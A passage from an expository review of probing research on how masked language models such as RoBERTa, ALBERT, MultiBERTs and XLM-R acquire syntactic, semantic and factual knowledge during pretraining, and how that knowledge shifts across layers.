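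BLiMP partly answers this objection, because it trains no classifier and the model still learned most of it early. But BLiMP is also an easier format than LAMA. A model that guesses gets half of the BLiMP pairs right, while on LAMA it has to find one word among thousands. The higher starting score also makes BLiMP's thresholds easier to reach. If the best BLiMP score is 90%, the 90% threshold is 81%, and a model that starts at 50% reaches it after 78% of its total improvement. A LAMA score that starts near zero needs almost exactly 90%. At the 97% threshold the difference is much smaller, about 93% compared with 97%.

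CAT provides a fairer comparison with BLiMP. Both score sentences by hiding one word at a time, and both test whether the better sentence gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues found slower and less stable learning on CAT, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The comparison still has a weakness, because they calculated learning progress from unsmoothed scores, and the best score on a fluctuating curve can come at almost any point by luck.

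Their fine-tuning experiments avoid some of these problems. They fine-tuned each of 14 checkpoints on standard benchmarks. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so it isn't a probe of what a checkpoint already contains. But two pairs of benchmarks share a format and differ in how much they rely on commonsense, and in both pairs the one that relies on it more needed more pretraining. WNLI needed more than MNLI, and both ask whether one sentence follows from another. Of the two question-answering benchmarks, ReCoRD needed more than SQuAD (here the full benchmark, not the LAMA version).

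### Different training texts

Liu and colleagues also trained separate RoBERTa models on 12 GB each of Wikipedia, news and stories. All three learned linguistic knowledge before the other kinds, but the choice of text affected how they learned facts far more than how they learned grammar. The stories model learned the LAMA facts very slowly, probably because stories contain few of them. The Wikipedia model learned them faster than the news model, which may be because three of the four LAMA sources draw on Wikipedia. The stories model also did worst on most commonsense tests, although other researchers have often used stories to study commonsense.

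LKT scores depended less on the training text than BLiMP scores did. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the LKT classifier gets extra training, which supports the worry that a classifier can hide differences between models.

The smaller corpora help rule out the explanation that facts come late because the model has not yet reached the sentences that state them. At the rate of the main run, one pass through 12 GB takes about 21,000 updates. If these runs also lasted 1 million updates, as their shared settings imply, the model processed every sentence about 47 times, and had seen them all once after about 2% of training. Facts still came later than grammar. A more likely explanation is that the model needs to see a fact many times, whereas almost every sentence trains it in grammar.

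Tripling the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 GB made no substantial difference to the final scores, even for facts. A 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories led to faster learning and better scores on every kind of knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more than quantity. The result fits that explanation, but the mixture was also three times as large as the full Wikipedia corpus, and they had no single-domain corpus of the same size to compare it with.

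### Do syntax and semantics also come in order?

The RoBERTa study separates language from facts better than it separates syntax from semantics. The checkpoint experiment by Nikoulina and colleagues is more useful for distinguishing syntax from semantics. They trained their own RoBERTa on WikiText-103, a corpus of about 103 million words, and probed it during the first 200 passes through the corpus. Scores for parts of speech, constituents and dependencies peaked after 30 to 60 passes, while scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving.

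All of these tests used trained probes, so this order can't come from testing some knowledge with classifiers and some with the model's own predictions. The model reached its best checkpoint at around 450 passes, so syntax peaked within roughly the first 7 to 13% of those passes.

The two RoBERTa studies appear to differ on named entities. In the 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, the model learned them about as quickly as parts of speech, but in this one it learned them more slowly. Both results can be right, because one study measured when the model came close to its best score on a task and the other measured when its score stopped improving.

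Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, concluded that syntax and semantics develop simultaneously. They trained ALBERT, a small relative of BERT whose layers all share the same weights, for 1 million steps on 16 GB of text, and probed it for parts of speech, constituents, coreference and semantic roles. Scores on all four tasks rose together. Those for parts of speech and constituents improved very quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving, while those for semantic roles peaked at about 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. The researchers saw similar trends in BERT and ELECTRA.

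They did find an order in another experiment, which tested how well ALBERT could recover words from its own output vectors. It learned to recover function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. More common types of words mostly came earlier, but frequency did not fully predict the order.

Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, used a larger set of tasks, but their results don't settle the question. They tested a BERT model and T5-small, which reads text with one half of its network and generates text with the other. In BERT, scores on word-form properties, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, were stable from about step 20,000. Scores on syntax fluctuated for longer, and one island test never stabilized. Scores on discourse tests, such as working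 out where a misplaced sentence belongs in a paragraph, started low and improved very slowly.

Voloshina and colleagues found no significant difference in when the models learned word forms and syntax. Discourse came later, but on some discourse tests the models did no better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The order from grammar to discourse therefore partly reflects how little the models learned of what those tests measure.

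A test of humour is another reason to doubt that models always learn meaning late. Gjinika, Arici and colleagues found in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects* that three small GPT-style models learned to distinguish jokes from other sentences about as early as they learned grammar. But the other sentences came from headlines and Wikipedia, so the probe could have relied on style rather than humour.

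### Do facts keep improving?

Chiang and colleagues also appear to contradict the finding that factual knowledge grows slowly, writing in their abstract that linguistic and world knowledge "do not generally improve as pretraining proceeds". But in the body of the paper, they write that ALBERT does generally gain world knowledge, though the facts it can recall keep changing. Their evidence supports the second description. The model learned some relations, such as which company makes a product, and never learned others, such as a person's religion. It learned what things are named after and later forgot. They suggest that the model remembers facts from recent training text and forgets those from much earlier text.

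One reported example of forgetting is weaker than it looks because the answer is in the prompt. ALBERT completed "Hamburg airport is named after" correctly at step 200,000 but gave words like "him" at steps 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. This may show a change in whether the model copies a name from the prompt more than the loss of a fact.

Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tests. The ALBERT study used only part of T-REx, on which RoBERTa also levelled off quickly. RoBERTa's continued improvement was on SQuAD and ConceptNet. This explains much of the difference, but the models may matter too. ALBERT has 12 million parameters, about a tenth as many as RoBERTa-base, and a small model may have less room to keep old facts while it learns new ones. The ALBERT researchers did not repeat the fact test on their larger BERT and ELECTRA models, so this possibility remains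 untested.

### What these studies can show about depth

The 2021 results don't show the order in which RoBERTa's layers encode knowledge, even linguistic knowledge. The LKT classifier takes a mixture of all the layers as input, so its score might not change if information about parts of speech moved from one layer to another. The mixing weights could have revealed such a move, but Liu and colleagues don't report them. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues later recorded mixing weights at every checkpoint of a series of BERT models.

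Chiang and colleagues probed ALBERT one layer at a time, and their main results come from layer 8 of 12. The score for semantic roles declined there after step 150,000, which could mean that ALBERT lost some of the information or moved it to another layer.

They also compared layers and found little sign that ALBERT's layers developed in order from input to output. Layers near the output started with worse part-of-speech scores than layers near the input, but then improved steeply and overtook them. A mainly diagonal attention pattern appeared in layer 8 before layer 2, and in layer 1 last. This is only weak evidence about BERT or RoBERTa, because ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so its lower layers can't be trained before its upper ones.

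Local syntax and coreference would be the most useful pair for testing rank match, because their order across BERT's layers is the best established. Coreference is not among the five LKT tasks that Liu and colleagues single out, and Nikoulina and colleagues left it out of their checkpoint experiment. Chiang and colleagues included it and found that performance on it rose along with performance on parts of speech. If their result holds more widely, models learn local syntax and coreference at nearly the same time, despite their clear order across layers.

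## BERT measured over time and depth together

The RoBERTa and ALBERT experiments show when a model learns a property, but little about how the property's depth changes during training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured time and depth in the same BERT models. They found that BERT learned much of its syntax before different tasks had settled in different layers. By the end of training, the order of the properties by depth loosely matched the order in which BERT had learned them. But most properties first appeared at a different depth from where they ended up, which counts against the idea that properties grow in place.

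### Fifty-eight checkpoints of five models

The models come from *The MultiBERTs*, an earlier project in which Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the 12-layer BERT with different random starting weights and orders of training text. They did this because a finding about one trained model might not hold for another trained in the same way. For five of the copies, or *seeds*, they also released checkpoints from a run of 2 million steps, twice as long as BERT's original training.

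That series has no trained checkpoint before step 20,000, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeated the early part of training from the same starting weights. They saved the model at step 10, every 100 steps up to step 1,000, and then every 1,000 steps. The original training text was not public, so they assembled a similar collection from Wikipedia and books. Scores from the two series agree well where they overlap, between steps 20,000 and 40,000.

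This gave them 29 early and 29 official checkpoints for each of five seeds, or 290 models. With nine tasks, that makes 2,610 probes. Each probe is linear and takes a weighted mixture of all the layers as input, as in the BERT study by Tenney and colleagues.

| Task | What the probe predicts for each token |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | One of 51 tags |
| Dependencies | Its relation to the word it depends on (36 kinds) |
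| Semantic tags | One of 69 categories of word meaning |
| Named entities | Whether it belongs to a name, and which of 18 types |
| Coreference | Whether it belongs to an expression that corefers with another |
| Topic | Which of 20 mailing lists the message comes from |
| Sentiment | Whether the movie review is positive or negative |
| Inference | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither |
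| Question answering | Whether it belongs to the answer |

The coreference task is easier than the edge-probing version because the probe only has to mark each expression as coreferring with something, rather than match two particular expressions. It may do well by recognising pronouns. The two versions may therefore give different results for when BERT learns coreference and which layers encode it.

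The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Without this equal weighting, a probe could score above 95% on entities by correctly labelling most tokens as "not a name".

### Why codelength can fall while accuracy stands still

When a score levels off, the model may have stopped learning, or the score may be too coarse to show further change. Codelength helps to distinguish the two. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it with two people. Alice has the model's vectors and the correct labels, while Bob has only the vectors. To send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, Alice can train a probe, send it to him, and then send the extra information he needs to get from its predictions to the correct labels. The codelength is the total cost:

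$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{x,y} \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels. Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a probe with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct label $y$ for the vector $x$. A label with probability 1 takes no bits, and a label with probability one half takes one bit.

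The second term is the description length of the probe. Training produces a distribution $\beta$ over suitable values for each weight. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on another distribution, $\gamma$, which gives more probability to weights close to zero. The KL divergence measures how far $\beta$ departs from $\gamma$, so a probe with many precise weights has a longer description than one with a few roughly specified weights.

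Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on each of 1,000 tokens at one checkpoint, and 0.9 at a later one, its accuracy is 100% both times, but the number of bits needed to encode the labels falls from about 737 to 152. Encoding the probe can also take fewer bits if the later vectors separate the classes clearly enough for a simpler probe to work.

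In Voita and Titov's experiments with ELMo, part-of-speech probes on layers 1 and 2 were almost equally accurate, at 97.5% and 97.3%, but the codelength for layer 2 was about a fifth longer, at 103,000 bits compared with 85,000. When they retrained the probes with different random seeds, the more accurate layer varied between runs, but the codelengths remained clearly different.

### Subspace angles

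Codelength measures how much a probe can extract from the vectors. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also asked whether two probes use the same part of those vectors. A linear probe has one set of weights for each label. Each set is a direction in the 768-dimensional space of BERT's vectors, and together these directions span a *subspace*.

To compare the subspaces of two probes A and B, they compute an orthonormal basis for each (perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it), written as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ then give the angles between the subspaces:

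$$\text{angle}_i = \arccos(\sigma_i)$$

An angle of 0° means the probes share a direction, and 90° means they have nothing in common. In two dimensions, probes that read the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart.

Probes for the same task at the same step in models with different seeds were more than 80° apart. Two networks can hold the same information in differently numbered dimensions, so this doesn't show that the models learned different things. The centre of gravity doesn't depend on that numbering and varied little between seeds, so the depth results are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

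### What BERT learned, and when

BERT got better at predicting masked words after about 100 steps, but the probing scores improved much later, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. A model can predict masked words somewhat better by learning only which words are common, which may explain the delay. By step 10,000, BERT had processed about 133 million tokens and was 0.5% of the way through the run.

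Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treat a task as converged when it passes 90% of its final score, much like the threshold for learning progress. Parts of speech and topic converged by about step 10,000, and semantic tags followed a similar course. Dependencies and coreference also made most of their gains by then, but kept rising slowly and converged at around step 100,000. Entities were still improving after that. Sentiment and inference improved early and again, by less, after step 100,000. Question answering also improved late, but its score stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

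The paper's abstract describes syntax as acquired rapidly, after 0.5% of training. This is true of parts of speech, but dependencies took about ten times as long to converge. Semantic tags, which classify the meanings of words, stabilized before dependencies did. So BERT learned some semantics before it finished learning syntax.

The results for parts of speech and coreference also help resolve the apparent conflict with ALBERT, where Chiang and colleagues found that the two rose together. In BERT, both rose steeply over the same 9,000 steps, then kept improving slowly for different lengths of time. A study of the curves' overall shape could easily miss that difference, and it is even harder to see because untrained models already score high on both tasks.

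Codelength shows that learning continued after the scores had levelled off. BERT's encoding of parts of speech kept getting more compact after step 10,000, although F1 had converged. For coreference, inference and question answering, F1 improved little while codelength kept falling. An acquisition step is therefore better understood as the point when a property becomes easy to read than when the model has finished learning it.

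The subspace for a task also kept rotating during training. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, it turned by around 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, it turned by only 5 to 20° between checkpoints, even though these were many more steps apart.

### When the layers separated

At the start of training, the layers a probe uses for a task are little evidence of what BERT encodes, because the model has not learned anything yet. The probes for sentiment and inference relied almost entirely on the last layer. Those for dependencies, semantic tags and entities gave large weights to both early and late layers.

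Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centres of gravity of all nine tasks fell into the lower half of the model. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret this as the start of a bottom-up process, in which the most useful information is at first in the word vectors at layer 0. As the layers just above learn to add context, giving those layers more weight improves the probes' results, and the centres of gravity rise. They rose together until about step 10,000, while the scores improved steeply.

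The tasks began to separate by depth only then, and they kept separating until about step 500,000. Topic moved to lower layers, while sentiment, inference and, to a lesser extent, question answering moved to higher ones. The syntactic tasks and the simpler semantic ones settled towards the middle.

This is why Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the traditional pipeline "actually emerges quite late". Step 500,000 is a quarter of the way through this run but halfway through BERT's original training. Probing a model at step 10,000 would show good scores for parts of speech and little sign of a layer order.

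But the resulting arrangement differs somewhat from the classical pipeline. Topic, sentiment and inference, none of which Tenney and colleagues tested, moved furthest apart. The tasks they did test (parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference) ended up close together in the middle.

Flat weights may account for some of this, because they also put the centre of gravity in the middle. In the later checkpoints the weights were more spread out across the layers, most of all for parts of speech. A task that "converges towards the middle" may therefore have come to use many layers rather than moved to layer 6.

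Fayyaz and colleagues' objection to mixing weights may matter more here than in the finished BERT. If vector lengths changed during training, the centres of gravity could shift without any information moving between layers. Computing expected layers at each checkpoint would avoid this problem.

### Testing the match task by task

The next table combines the two sets of results. It leaves out question answering because BERT scored near chance on it, so the scores can't show when BERT learned the task. It counts semantic tags, entities and coreference among the simpler semantic tasks that settled in the middle.

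| Task | When the score levelled off | Depth after separation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | By about step 10,000 | Lower |
| Parts of speech | By about step 10,000 | Middle |
| Semantic tags | By about step 10,000 | Middle |
| Dependencies | Around step 100,000 | Middle |
| Coreference | Around step 100,000 | Middle |
| Named entities | Still rising after step 100,000 | Middle |
| Sentiment | Second gain after step 100,000 | Higher |
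| Inference | Second gain after step 100,000 | Higher |

Eight tasks form 28 pairs. In 13 pairs, the task that levelled off earlier is also encoded lower in the network. No pair has the opposite order, but the other 15 are tied in time, depth or both. The two orders therefore appear to match coarsely, but all 13 pairs include topic, sentiment or inference. The other five tasks do not differ in depth, so there is no layer order to compare with the order in which they were learned.

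The result also depends on when BERT is taken to have learned sentiment and inference. Their gain after step 100,000 was small compared with their early growth. If the early growth is what counts, they belong with parts of speech in the first group. They would then come before dependencies, coreference and entities in time but sit above them in the layers, so six pairs would have opposite orders in time and depth, and only three would have the same order.

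BERT learned topic early and encoded it in low layers, so topic fits the rank match well. But it doesn't fit the usual account of syntax before semantics, because a message's topic is part of its meaning. A likely reason is that individual words can reveal the topic. A message that contains "goalie" probably comes from the hockey list, whatever its grammar. The angles between subspaces are consistent with this, because the topic subspace overlapped most with those for entities and semantic tags, which also depend heavily on particular words.

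Entities fit this pattern less well. Performance on them was among the last to level off during training, along with sentiment and inference, but they ended up in the middle layers with parts of speech. So how long BERT takes to learn a property can be a poor guide to how many layers it needs to compute it.

Expected layers allow a finer comparison, because they separate tasks that the mixing weights leave close together. In finished BERT models, they put parts of speech below dependencies and entities, and coreference above all three. Comparing that order with these acquisition times gives:

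- **Same order (3 pairs):** parts of speech with dependencies, with entities and with coreference.
- **Tied in time (1 pair):** dependencies and coreference.
- **Opposite order (1 pair):** entities level off after coreference but sit below it.

All three matching pairs involve parts of speech, so the match shows only that BERT learns parts of speech first and encodes them in lower layers than the other three properties. If BERT learned the four properties in a random order, parts of speech would still come first one time in four. The comparison also mixes two versions of the coreference task, which weakens it further.

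### Why this counts against growth in place

Growth in place requires each property to appear first at the depth where it ends up. Parts of speech converged by about step 10,000, while the centres of gravity of all the tasks were still rising together. The tasks separated into different layers over the following 490,000 steps. BERT therefore learned syntax without needing separate layers for it, and the final layer order can't be why it learned parts of speech first.

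Up to step 10,000, the centres of gravity rose for all the tasks at the same time, simple and complex alike. The rise resembles a network developing from the bottom, but if the layers had developed in place, syntax would have settled in the lower ones before the higher ones encoded semantics. In the multilingual model XLM-R, linguistic information moves down during training instead.

Sentiment and inference come closer to the strong form. Their late gains came at about the time they moved to higher layers, as if the last part of each task needed those layers. But before the move, BERT had already learned much of what the probes could detect. The timing also can't show whether the move caused the gains, the gains caused the move, or something else caused both.

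The angles between task subspaces show a similar pattern of sharing and specialising. The subspaces for parts of speech and dependencies were very similar, and the coreference subspace was close to both at first, probably because all three tasks benefit from recognising pronouns. The subspaces for inference and question answering overlapped with each other, and later with the one for sentiment. These similarities grew stronger between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and then weakened.

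However, some of the overlap was there before training. An untrained model still gives each word its own vector, so two probes can look similar just because their labels depend on the same words. The increase and later decrease in overlap are better evidence about learning than the overlap itself.

### Open and closed classes

BERT learned some classes within a task much later than others, which an average over the whole task can hide. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore scored each part of speech, entity type and dependency relation separately.

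| Task | Little change after step 10,000 | Later improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Most classes, including determiners and pronouns | Nouns |
| Named entities | Most classes, including times and numbers | Persons and organisations especially, also events and products |
| Dependencies | Function-word relations | Relations of nouns; clauses, up to about step 100,000; modifiers, from about step 100,000 |

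Determiners and pronouns are *closed classes*, with a small and nearly fixed set of members. Words like "the" and "she" appear so often in training text that a model soon has little left to learn about them. Nouns and the names of people and organisations are *open classes*, which keep gaining members. Many of these words are rare, and BERT improves as it trains on more of them.

The division doesn't follow the line between syntax and semantics. Nouns kept improving even though they belong to a syntactic task, while times and numbers, which belong to the entity task, soon stopped improving. Much of the difference in acquisition time between parts of speech and entities may come from how many open classes each task contains. Macro-F1 strengthens the effect because it counts rare types of name as much as common ones. This may also help explain why entities came late here but early in the RoBERTa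 study by Liu and colleagues.

It may also explain why BERT learns entities late in training but doesn't encode them in its highest layers. As with facts, learning that a name belongs to a company takes exposure to that name, not more layers. Nouns show a similar mismatch: they kept improving for longer than any other part of speech during BERT's training, but needed fewer layers than verbs in the Dutch BERT models that de Vries and colleagues studied. This comparison is only suggestive because it spans different languages and models.

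Müller-Eberstein and colleagues give a different reason for the late improvement on clauses and modifiers. A clause can be many words away from the word it depends on, and they suggest that after about 100,000 steps BERT became better at using distant context. They suggest this also helped with sentiment, inference and question answering. These tasks moved to higher layers at around the same time, so the explanation would connect their late learning with greater depth. It remains a hypothesis, because the study didn't test the effect of distance directly.

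### How far the results carry

The time course seems to hold across different kinds of text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained probes for parts of speech, entities and coreference on news and magazines and tested them on conversations and web pages. They also tested the dependency and sentiment probes on tweets. Scores were generally lower on the new text, but they still rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and scores for entities improved for longer than those for parts of speech or dependencies.

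Fine-tuning gave a similar result without a linear probe. The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million, and the largest gains on most tasks came between steps 1,000 and 20,000. Part-of-speech tagging reached its final score without pretraining, because the model could learn the task from the labelled examples. Scores on dependencies kept improving with more pretraining up to the last checkpoint. The fine-tuned model became usable for question answering only after step 20,000, although linear probes for that task stayed close to chance throughout pretraining.

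Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used linear probes so that they could compare subspaces, but they acknowledge that such probes may miss complex information, especially about inference and question answering. BERT could appear to learn these tasks late partly because it takes time to arrange the information in a form that a linear probe can detect.

They also stress that the study is correlational. It shows that late gains and layer separation occurred together, but finding out why would require changing the training and observing the effect on a particular task, which the study did not do.

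All 290 models are versions of the 12-layer BERT. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues expect larger GPT-style models to develop similarly, but they couldn't test this because performance had already converged at the earliest available checkpoint. *PolyPythias* (2025) has since added 45 training runs to the GPT-style Pythia series, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across those seeds, with some exceptions, so a result from one Pythia run is less likely to be a fluke. But this doesn't show whether such models also learn syntax before their layers separate.

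## XLM-R: linguistic information that moves to lower layers

In BERT, the depth of every task rose early in training, and the tasks separated into different layers much later. XLM-R is also a 12-layer masked model, but it learns from text in 100 languages, and its layers changed in nearly the opposite way. *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found that linguistic information was readable in the upper layers early in training and became readable in lower layers later. XLM-R still learned syntax before semantics.

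### The replica and its probes

Blevins and colleagues needed checkpoints from throughout training, so they trained their own copy of XLM-R-base (270 million parameters) for 1.5 million updates. They saved it every 5,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 50,000 steps after that, which gave them 39 checkpoints, the first at step 5,000. Each update used 1,024 examples, compared with 8,192 in the original, so the copy processed an eighth as many examples in the same number of updates. It did slightly worse than the original within languages (87.2% against 89.7% on parts of speech) and about equally well in transfer between languages.

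They trained linear probes for four tasks, starting with identifying parts of speech. The second, *arc prediction*, is deciding whether two words have a dependency link, such as the one between "brown" and "fox" in "The quick brown fox jumps", and the third, *arc classification*, is deciding what kind of link it is. The fourth, XNLI, is a multilingual version of inference. The first three tasks cover 44 languages and XNLI covers 15.

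These probes take one layer at a time as input, unlike those that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used on BERT. Most of the experiments use only the last layer.

### Syntax before inference, within each language

Blevins and colleagues set the threshold for learning progress at 98%. Every language reached this level on arc prediction by step 20,000, or 1.3% of training. Most reached it on parts of speech by step 50,000, but most needed more than 100,000 steps on XNLI.

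Thirteen languages appear in all four tests. In 12 of them, the model learned parts of speech and arc prediction first, then arc labels, then inference. It usually learned the first two within one checkpoint of each other, so their relative order means little.

The 12 languages are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be, because they share one network and one training run. The model approached its best XNLI inference scores late in training, but those scores were modest. They ranged from 53.8% to 62.9% across languages, and guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

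### Transfer between languages

To test transfer, Blevins and colleagues trained a probe on one language and tested it on another, for example from Japanese to English. This works only if the model encodes the property in a similar way in both languages. On average, a pair of languages reached the 98% threshold at these steps:

| Task | Average step for transfer |
|---|---|
| Arc prediction | 115,000 |
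| Parts of speech | 200,000 |
| Arc labels | 209,000 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 274,000 |

The averages still run from syntax to inference, but only about 21% of the pairs followed the expected order. If the order of the four tasks were random for each pair, about 4% would match the expected order, or 8% if parts of speech and arc prediction could come in either order. The observed 21% is better than chance but far below 12 out of 13 (about 92%).

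The averages for parts of speech and arc labels are only 9,000 steps apart, while the checkpoints at that stage are 50,000 steps apart, so small fluctuations could easily swap their order. On the three syntactic tasks, language pairs with less similar syntax took longer to reach 95% of their best transfer score, with correlations of about 0.5, but on XNLI the correlation was only 0.08. A large difference in syntax between two languages may delay the transfer of syntax without delaying that of inference, which could reverse the order in which they transfer.

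A later study of BLOOM, a family of GPT-style multilingual models, suggests that languages gradually come to share representations. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, measured how well each neuron predicts concepts such as "house" in different languages. At training step 1,000, the neurons that predicted a concept well in one language often differed from those that did so in another. By step 400,000, they matched much better. The transfer results for XLM-R may therefore show when two languages come to share an encoding, which can be long after the model has learned the property in each.

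### From the last layer to lower ones

In many languages, scores on XLM-R's last layer declined later in training, even though the model kept improving at predicting masked words in every language. Blevins and colleagues probed the inner layers for arc labels and inference, using four languages for each task, to find out whether those layers still held the information. On average, the best inner layer scored 7.59 percentage points higher than the last layer on arc labels and 2.93 points higher on inference.

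They tracked this change with an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how well a probe does on each layer. They call it the expected best layer, but *performance-weighted average layer* is a clearer name, because Tenney and colleagues' expected layer uses the gain from adding each layer instead. If $r^{(\ell)}$ is the relative score of a probe on layer $\ell$, the measure can be written as

$$\text{performance-weighted average layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \cdot r^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} r^{(\ell)}}$$

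Suppose that the relative scores on layers 1 to 4 of a small model are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 early in training. The average layer, weighted by score, is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8)/2.0 = 3.0. If the scores later become 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the average falls to 7.5/3.0 = 2.5, both because the lower layers improve and because the top layer gets worse.

In XLM-R, the average fell in all eight cases:

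| Language | Fall for arc labels (layers) | Fall for inference (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 2.79 | Not tested |
| Czech | 1.79 | Not tested |
| English | 1.61 | 2.25 |
| Hindi | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Bulgarian | Not tested | 2.49 |
| Chinese | Not tested | 0.77 |

Neither task consistently moved further. Inference moved further than arc labels in English, but less far in Hindi.

Transfer between languages also moved to lower layers, by an average of 1.10 layers for arc labels and 1.02 for inference. Word alignment matches the words of an English sentence with those of its translation by comparing their vectors, and its average layer fell by 0.83 to 2.41 layers, depending on the language. Word alignment doesn't require training a classifier, so the downward movement can't just be a side effect of training probes.

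Information shared between languages seems not to move fully into the lowest layers. Throughout training, layers 0 to 4 often did much worse on transfer between languages than the middle and upper layers. Blevins and colleagues suggest this is because the languages are better aligned in later layers.

Saying that information "moves" is a simplification. Each layer uses the output of the one below, so the lower layers must already have contained what the upper ones needed to compute the arc labels. After XLM-R had trained for longer, a linear probe could extract the labels directly from the lower layers.

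### Why the order of learning can survive the move

If XLM-R passes the threshold for arc labels before the one for inference, later movement of information to lower layers doesn't change that order. The movement does contradict the idea that information grows in place, because the information was readable near the top before it became easy to read in lower layers.

But the acquisition steps come from the last layer, which gets worse during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last layer's score for arc labels peaks at 80% and passes 98% of that peak, 78.4%, at step 50,000. If layer 8 keeps improving to 88%, its threshold is 86.2%, which it might pass only at step 400,000. Arc labels would then count as learned at step 50,000 or step 400,000, depending on the layer. The inner layers' advantage over the last is larger for arc labels than for inference, so using the best layer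 for each task could delay the acquisition step for arc labels more and narrow the gap between the two tasks. Blevins and colleagues don't report the acquisition order for the inner layers.

Their results also leave rank match open, because they measured how far arc labels and inference moved without comparing the final depths of the two tasks.

### Upwards in BERT, downwards in XLM-R

XLM-R may differ from BERT because its checkpoints start too late to show an early climb. BERT's climb ended at around step 10,000, after about 2.6 million training examples. By its first checkpoint, at step 5,000, XLM-R had already processed about 5.1 million examples, though these were spread over 100 languages. It could have had a similar climb before then, followed by the downward movement.

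Missing early checkpoints could explain the difference for syntax, but not for inference. In BERT, inference moved to higher layers between steps 10,000 and 500,000. The XLM-R checkpoints cover that whole range, but inference moved to lower layers in XLM-R.

The last layer's decline can't explain the shift either, at least for most of the languages. If all 12 layers have equal scores, the performance-weighted average is layer 6.5, and reducing the last layer's score to zero lowers it only to 6.0. If scores rise in proportion to depth, the same loss lowers the average by about 0.7 layers. That is enough to explain the fall of 0.43 on Hindi inference and nearly enough for Chinese, but the other six falls all exceed one layer. Unless the information was initially concentrated in the very top layers, the layers below must also have changed. Blevins and colleagues observed that lower layers often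 kept improving late in training.

Later work on the same checkpoints gives a possible reason for the last layer's decline. In *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, De Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025) compared sentence vectors directly, without training a probe. To test for meaning, they checked whether the vector for "The weather is nice today" was closer to that of its French translation than to that of a French sentence about buying groceries. To test for language, they checked whether two English sentences with different meanings were closer to each other than an English sentence was to a French one. By the end of training, the model's ability to distinguish meanings dipped slightly in the last layer, while its ability to distinguish languages rose. This makes sense if the last layer has to predict a word in a particular language. Riemenschneider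 and Frank suggest a similar explanation for BLOOM, where the language of a sentence becomes harder to identify from the middle layers but stays easy to identify from the last ones.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that the model may lose information because many languages compete for its limited capacity. If languages with more training text were crowding out those with less, the ones with less should lose more information. But on arc labels and inference, languages with more training text tended to lose more. There was no strong pattern across all the tasks.

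Models trained mainly on English can also lose readable information. Chiang and colleagues found that ALBERT's part-of-speech scores in the layers near the output rose quickly and then declined. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes of two GPT-style models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, became worse at identifying a word's dictionary form as training went on, although its grammatical inflection remained easy to identify in Pythia. The downward movement seen in XLM-R may still require training on many languages. None of these studies tested this by training the same model on English alone and tracking it with the same measure.

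The choice of depth measure is the hardest explanation to rule out. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used the centre of gravity, not the performance-weighted average. If the lower layers improve until they are nearly as good as the upper ones, the performance-weighted average falls towards the middle. But the mixing probe used to compute the centre of gravity could still put most of its weight on the upper layers if they remain slightly better. The same model could therefore show downward movement on one measure but not on the other.

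The sentence comparisons by de Seyssel and colleagues add to this doubt. In the same XLM-R checkpoints, the ability to distinguish meanings improved in all layers, especially the deeper ones, with no general shift to lower layers. Word alignment did move to lower layers, but it compares single words rather than whole sentences, so the two results may reflect different kinds of information.

The two depth measures have not been compared on the same series of checkpoints. Blevins and colleagues released all 39 of their checkpoints, and the BERT checkpoints are also public, so researchers could calculate both measures for both models without new pretraining. If linguistic information still moved in opposite directions in BERT and XLM-R on the same measure, the choice of measure could not fully explain the difference, and the training languages would be a more plausible cause. Testing that would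 require training the same model on one language and on many.

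## GPT-style models: syntax and semantics across Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

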